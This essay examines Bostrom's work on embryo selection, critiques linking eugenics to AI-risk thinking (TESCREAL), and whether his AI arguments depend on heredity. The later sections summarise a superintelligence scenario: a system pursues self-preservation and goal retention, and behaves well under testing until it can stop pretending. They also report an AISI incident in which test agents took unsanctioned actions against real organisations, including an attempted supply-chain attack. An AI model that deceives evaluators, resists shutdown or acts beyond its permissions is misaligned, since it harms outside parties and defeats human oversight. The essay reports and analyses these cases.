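
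In the main example in "The Reversal Test," a chemical that damages the brain gets into the water supply and nobody can remove it. Scientists develop a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to make up for the damage, and everyone takes it. Years later the chemical starts to disappear, so people will become cleverer than they were before the accident. Hardly anyone would want to poison the water again to prevent this. But the outcome would be the same if people had enhanced themselves without the accident, so an objection to that outcome needs some basis other than a preference for keeping intelligence at its current level.

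The example is a good answer to vague fears about a cleverer population. It applies much less to embryo selection, because the gene therapy improves people who already exist, while selection brings one child into existence instead of another, without making anyone cleverer. The test also deals only with consequences, so someone who thinks that choosing children by their genes is wrong in itself can accept all of it and still object to selection.

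Bostrom responds to that sort of objection in "In Defense of Posthuman Dignity" (2005), a reply to writers such as Leon Kass who fear that enhancement would degrade human beings. He distinguishes dignity as moral status, the right to a basic level of respect, from dignity as excellence or nobility. He argues that posthumans could have both, and that recognizing their status need not reduce anyone else's, just as Western societies extended full status to women and non-white people without taking it from those who already had it. This counts against Denbow's claim that Bostrom consistently ranks the worth of individuals by cognitive ability. Dignity as excellence does come in degrees, so he is committed to the common view that some people are more admirable than others.

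### Disability, inequality and pressure

Denbow also attributes to Bostrom "a deep fear of disability" and says he regards widespread disability as the worst fate for humanity. Her evidence is his reference to events that would "cripple" the potential of intelligent life, a metaphor about the future of civilization. A stronger disability objection, made in The New Atlantis, is that discarding low-scoring embryos expresses the attitude that genes determine a person's worth.

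The usual reply is that people can value an ability without looking down on those who lack it. Bostrom calls it an outrage that iodine deficiency still lowers intelligence in poor regions when iodized salt would prevent it, and nobody takes this as an insult to the people affected. But iodine helps a particular child, whereas selection changes which child is born. Disabled people who hear selection as a judgment about whether people like them should be born are responding to a real difference, even if the parents intend no such judgment.

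On inequality, The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, has published the argument that polygenic testing, which costs thousands of dollars, could give the children of the rich better odds of health and possibly talent. The proposed remedy is a right to basic reproductive selection, which European countries could provide through public health care. In Human Progress' *The Potential of Embryonic Screening*, the philosopher Jessica Flanigan replies that new technologies usually start out expensive, and that nobody would have banned computers just because only the rich could use the first ones. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because someone who couldn't afford a computer in 1985 could buy one later, but a person born before embryo selection became cheap can't have it done afterward.

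Shulman and Bostrom's own scenarios support the worry about inequality. They thought that if a tenth of parents chose the best of ten embryos, a large fraction of Harvard undergraduates might come from selected embryos, and the next generation of selected people might dominate the most cognitively demanding professions. Those scenarios assume near-perfect prediction, so for now inequality in health care and schooling matters far more.

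The last objection is that parents would not really be free to refuse. Bostrom predicts that reluctant couples might join in so that their child would not be at a disadvantage. Defenders can answer that parents already face this kind of pressure over schools and tutoring, and that a ban would override their choices far more directly. That is a fair answer to the charge of coercion, but it does not show that each family would follow its own idea of a good life.

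A belief in a moral duty to select would add to the pressure. In *A not so new eugenics*, Sparrow criticizes John Harris and Julian Savulescu, two philosophers who think parents are obligated to enhance their children. He argues that a duty to have the best child possible would lead toward a world much like the one the old eugenicists wanted. The argument applies less to Bostrom, because the FAQ only raises such a duty as an arguable view, but it shows why parents may make similar choices even if the duty is left to their conscience.

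### The practice in 2025 and 2026

Companies now sell what Shulman and Bostrom forecast. Quillette's *Embryo Selection* (2025) describes a market, including Orchid, Herasight and Nucleus Genomics, in which firms offer screening for disease risk and for traits such as intelligence, height and eye color. *How to Make Superbabies*, an essay by advocates of genetic enhancement, estimates that Herasight's service, when the company was called Heliospect, added three to seven IQ points, depending mainly on the number of embryos. The low end agrees with the independent estimates. Gaining seven points from ten embryos would require a score that captured about 18% of the variance, which is above Gusev's ceiling. Much of the current criticism is therefore about whether companies are honest with parents, who may pay a great deal for a difference they could never detect in their own child.

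The law varies greatly between countries. No federal law in the United States restricts which traits parents may select for, and the Pulitzer Center describes the country as a destination for fertility patients from around the world. British law allows embryo testing for serious genetic conditions and a few other medical purposes, but not for intelligence. Germany permits genetic testing of embryos only where there is a high risk of serious hereditary disease, stillbirth or miscarriage.

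In *Techno-natalism*, Faria (2025) treats low birth rates as a threat to nations' geopolitical competitiveness and considers how reproductive technologies, including polygenic screening, might help. Such technologies already account for around 6% to 7% of births in Israel and Denmark. Programs in those countries help people have children they want, but a government that paid for IVF to raise the number of births could later pay for screening to change the children's traits.

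Public opinion is mostly against selecting for intelligence. The Forum's wiki entry cites surveys in which between 13% and 28% of people approved. Shulman and Bostrom thought this might change quickly, as attitudes to IVF did after the first IVF baby was born in 1978. Iterated selection is further off because it depends on human eggs and sperm made from stem cells. The entry reports a median forecast of 2033 for the first birth from such cells, but ten safe rounds of selection would require much more progress than a single birth.

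## Do these writings bear on arguments about AI risk?

Some critics think the eugenic ideas they find in Bostrom's work also lie behind the effort to build advanced AI. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Torres made the fullest version of this case in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a 2024 article in the journal *First Monday*. The acronym stands for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism; Extropianism, the 1990s circle to whose mailing list Bostrom sent his email; singularitarianism, the expectation that superhuman machine intelligence will arrive fairly soon; cosmism, which looks forward to humanity's descendants spreading through space; rationalism, the community Yudkowsky founded to improve people's reasoning; effective altruism, which tries to work out from evidence how to do the most good; and longtermism.

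Gebru and Torres argue that values rooted in Anglo-American eugenics motivate much of the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at almost any intellectual task. They say racism, classism and ableism remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, and that its members use the language of "safety" to evade accountability.

Their history includes Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and soon afterward became president of Britain's Eugenics Society. Jaiswal (2025), summarizing the article for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, describes two waves of eugenics and gives the TESCREAL movements as an example of the second. The first wave tried to change who had children, while the second developed alongside genetic technology, which promised to change the children directly. In a later reference entry, Torres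 adds nineteenth-century Russian Cosmism as another root and says the movement centers on the hope that technology will create a new species of "posthumans".

On this account, the ranking of minds by intelligence connects breeding programs to machines. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, written with Serena Oduro of the Data & Society Research Institute, says the movements rely on the early eugenicists' conceptions of IQ. There is at least one direct link. When Microsoft researchers reported "sparks" of general intelligence in the model GPT-4 in 2023, they used a definition of intelligence from a statement that 52 academics signed in 1994, during the controversy over *The Bell Curve*, a book about IQ, class and race. The definition itself covers reasoning, planning, solving problems and learning from experience, and does not mention heredity or race.

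Bostrom is useful to Gebru and Torres because he belonged to several of the movements and wrote about both heredity and AI. They cite his 2002 remarks on "dysgenic" pressures, but another passage in the same article fits their account of the AI race better. In it, Bostrom lists superintelligence, an intellect far beyond any human's, among the technologies "especially worth promoting". He thought that developing it early would help with other dangers, and that people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point anyway. An AI company's founder could easily have taken this as encouragement.

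Even so, this is a history of why people want to build AGI, and it could be entirely accurate without settling whether AGI is dangerous. Gebru and Torres themselves think AGI is unsafe, and they urge researchers to work on defined tasks for which they can develop safety protocols instead of a system that is supposed to know everything.

### Replies to the acronym

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay in Asterisk, a magazine with ties to effective altruism, Brennan partly agrees with Torres. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will cause deaths, yet both assume that human minds aren't unique and that their descendants should spread across the stars. Outsiders who don't know about those assumptions will find the two men's disagreement baffling. But Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who holds one of the seven views as holding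 them all, when effective altruists quite often accept the arguments about AI risk and reject transhumanism.

Brennan also thinks the real disagreement is factual. On this view, whether AI deserves more worry than climate change depends on whether it might drive people extinct in 30 years, and "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it." That overstates the point, because how small a probability deserves attention depends on what someone thinks would be lost. Brennan says little about eugenics, so the essay leaves the historical claim mostly unanswered.

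Torres, one of transhumanism's harshest critics, unintentionally illustrates Brennan's point about separable beliefs by sharing much of the alarm about AI. According to Brennan, Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and has written that a global catastrophe is almost certain if technology keeps developing at its current rate.

Academics have also criticized the historical claim. The philosopher Seth Lazar calls the TESCREAL account "highly polemical" and says it leaves out many other strands in the history of AI. Torres answered that being polemical is in the eye of the beholder, but that doesn't address the other strands. People wanted thinking machines for military, commercial and purely scientific reasons long before the Extropians.

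The sociologist James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, a postdoctoral researcher at Vanderbilt University, went further and called the acronym a left-wing conspiracy theory that lumps together incompatible philosophies. They were still disputing it in 2025, on the Bungacast podcast episode *Are we living in fast times*. Hughes is not a neutral judge, since he and Bostrom founded the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies together in 2004. "Conspiracy" is also the wrong word for a claim that social circles overlapped, and in Bostrom's case they plainly did.

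### Does any step need a claim about heredity?

Bostrom's 2002 argument about AI takes up one paragraph. He imagines that people build the first superintelligent system and mistakenly give it the wrong goals, for example by making a means into the final aim. They ask it to solve a mathematical problem, and it converts the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. He explicitly assumes that the system's "enormous intellectual advantage" gives it the power to do this. Later in the article he adds a version in which the faulty system takes over and people's descendants get only a tiny part of the future they could have had.

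In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that machines could come to greatly outperform people in virtually every field. If this happened quickly, the first such system might gain enough of a lead to control the future. He also argues that intelligence and goals are largely independent (the "orthogonality thesis"), so a very capable system could have almost any final goal. But systems with very different goals would have reason to pursue many of the same means, such as staying switched on, keeping their goals unchanged and acquiring resources, and people would be in the way. Testing might not reveal the danger, because a system with bad goals would have reason to behave well until it was strong enough to stop pretending.

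Each step is open to dispute, but none depends on human genes, birth rates or differences between groups of people. Heredity is peripheral to the book. Bostrom treats embryo selection as one of several routes to greater intelligence, alongside AI and copying brains into computers, and having several makes it more likely that one works. Without the biological route, that supporting point would be slightly weaker, but the argument about machines would be the same.

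The argument in *Superintelligence* requires that one system can be much more capable than another, but this can be judged by comparing their performance task by task, without a single quantity like IQ. Bostrom also plays down the differences between people, placing the village idiot and Einstein almost side by side on a scale that extends to superintelligent machines.

Critics who distrust the idea of general intelligence could make a stronger case against Bostrom's assumption that a great intellectual advantage brings power. Carrying out a plan also takes materials, time and other people's cooperation, and a system could be brilliant at mathematics but poor at achieving its goals. This is a serious objection to Bostrom, and it does not depend on IQ testing.

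### What counts as lost potential

Bostrom's definition of existential risk depends on values, because applying the part about curtailed potential requires a view of what Earth-originating intelligent life ought to become. In 2002, Bostrom's answer was posthumanity. He counted a world where people survive but never become posthuman as an existential disaster, even if they were happy. He also wrote that a failure to develop technological civilization would be an existential disaster by definition. Many people, however, would regard a healthy, peaceful human world that lasted for a million years as a great success.

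So the definition does include a contested ideal. It differs from the old eugenicists' ideal because it compares present humanity as a whole with what might come after it, rather than sorting living people into better and worse stock. But both treat improving a kind of being as a goal in addition to the welfare of individuals. Someone who objects to eugenics for that reason has grounds to object here too.

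Another part of the article troubles critics more, with good reason. To explain what sets existential risks apart, Bostrom wrote that even the worst past catastrophes, including both world wars, were tragic for the people affected but, from the viewpoint of humankind as a whole, "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". He classed a Nazi-style regime lasting ten years as "endurable", while adding that this didn't make it acceptable and that it could be terminal for persecuted groups. Under this scheme, a harm that destroys one people belongs in the highest category only if it also threatens everyone's future.

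If only the deaths of living people count, the argument about badly programmed superintelligence still holds, since everyone dies in that scenario. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, enough to justify a great deal of effort without counting posthumans. But arguments that rest on minuscule probabilities then fail. A one-in-a-million chance amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which is terrible but comparable to many problems that governments already handle. It outweighs everything else only if the vast number of people who might live later are also counted.

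The choice of values also affects what to do about AI. If a permanent ban on superintelligence kept humanity from ever becoming posthuman, Bostrom's definition would put the ban in the same category as extinction. Someone who cares only about preventing extinction would not object to the ban on that ground. Considering only people now alive doesn't always favor caution, though. Bostrom noted in 2002 that if what matters is that these people become posthuman, even a smooth transition 80 years later would be a disaster, because nearly all of them would have died first. He called this a "loaded" supposition and left it unresolved.

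### Who still relies on Bostrom's judgment?

A reader can check an argument without trusting its author, but a probability estimate is harder to check. In 2002 Bostrom wrote that, in his "subjective opinion", it would be misguided to put the chance of existential disaster below 25%. Anyone who adopted that number was relying on his judgment, so the 1996 email and the loose reasoning about fertility could be relevant to them as signs of how carefully he handled evidence. His rough ranking of the ways humanity might go extinct would be an odd thing to rely on today, since it put badly programmed superintelligence fourth, just behind the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that gets shut down.

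When *Superintelligence* came out, no system existed that could have behaved as Bostrom described, so readers had to rely more on his judgment of what was realistic. They now have evidence about actual models. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), agents in a cybersecurity test had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations".

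In October, AISI examined why one of the models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people's programs depend on) in "Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident". The testers had given the agents open internet access and switched off some safety filters to find out what the models could do and whether people could misuse them for cyberattacks.

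The incident is direct evidence that capable models can act against real people and organizations without permission, though such actions are a long way from causing human extinction. That evidence would be the same if Bostrom had never published anything.

Other people's testimony has also largely replaced Bostrom's. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies current AI systems, told Rolling Stone in 2023 that he considered machines replacing humans as the "apex intelligence" a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination. Hinton could be wrong, but he came to the subject after decades of building the technology.

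### Smarter people as a safety plan

Bostrom's discussions of heredity and AI do overlap on the question of what to do. In *Superintelligence*, he asks whether raising human intelligence would make the arrival of superintelligent machines safer. Smarter researchers would probably build such machines sooner, but he leans toward thinking that enhancement would help. His reason is that engineers can improve AI by trial and error, while the problem of controlling a superintelligence may have to be solved by foresight, on the first try.

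Some writers on AI risk have since made this a larger part of their plans. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, call for an international halt to developing superintelligence and suggest making humans smarter as one way to use the time. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, works on human genetic enhancement largely for this reason.

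A selected embryo needs more than 20 years to become a researcher, and current selection adds only a few IQ points, so the plan would be useless without a decades-long halt to AI development or a much faster method that works on adults. Greater intelligence also doesn't guarantee good intentions. In one of the possible disasters Bostrom described in 2002, a human mind that has been copied into a computer and enhanced takes over the world for selfish ends.

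AI-risk thinking also comes closest here to what critics mean by eugenics. The purpose is to produce people clever enough to save humanity, which is a collective aim even if every parent takes part freely, so the usual defense of liberal eugenics doesn't cover it. A child conceived for that purpose might reasonably resent it. But someone can reject this proposal and still think that superintelligent AI would be dangerous, because enhancement is a proposed response to the danger and isn't part of the argument that the danger exists.

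### How far an idea's origin matters

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from ("genetic" here means "relating to origin"). For example, Francis Galton and his follower Karl Pearson were committed eugenicists, but researchers now use the correlation and regression methods they developed to measure racial bias in medical algorithms. On the other side of the debate, Brennan comes close to the same mistake by tracing Torres's critique to "a complete rejection of technological progress". Even if that describes Torres correctly, the critique could still be sound.

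A claim's origins matter more when people have to take it on trust, as with Bostrom's 25%. Origins can also affect which problems a field studies. Silva and Oduro used language models to classify the abstracts of 69,290 papers accepted at ten leading AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 0.5% to 6.4% of the total. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race, and it was central to none of them. 11% mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of papers on AI ethics.

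Part of that contrast comes from the method. Each paper received exactly one label, and the definition of "ethics" included discrimination, so a paper mainly about racial discrimination would normally be labeled "ethics" whatever its authors called it. The method less easily explains why only three of the 254 papers focused on race described racial harm in the language of safety.

Silva and Oduro say this neglect is "not an accident" but a feature of the field's intellectual roots. Their count can't establish that, because it measures what researchers study, not why they study it. Anyone who thought AI might soon kill everyone would prioritize that risk, whether they got the idea from Bostrom or from watching a model attack a stranger's software. The count does support the more modest complaint that a field claiming to protect humanity has paid very little attention to harms that fall on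 some people more than others. Companies can address those harms alongside the catastrophic ones, and Silva and Oduro found two whose safety frameworks do. NVIDIA's includes "unlawful discrimination at scale", and Cohere's includes discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use.
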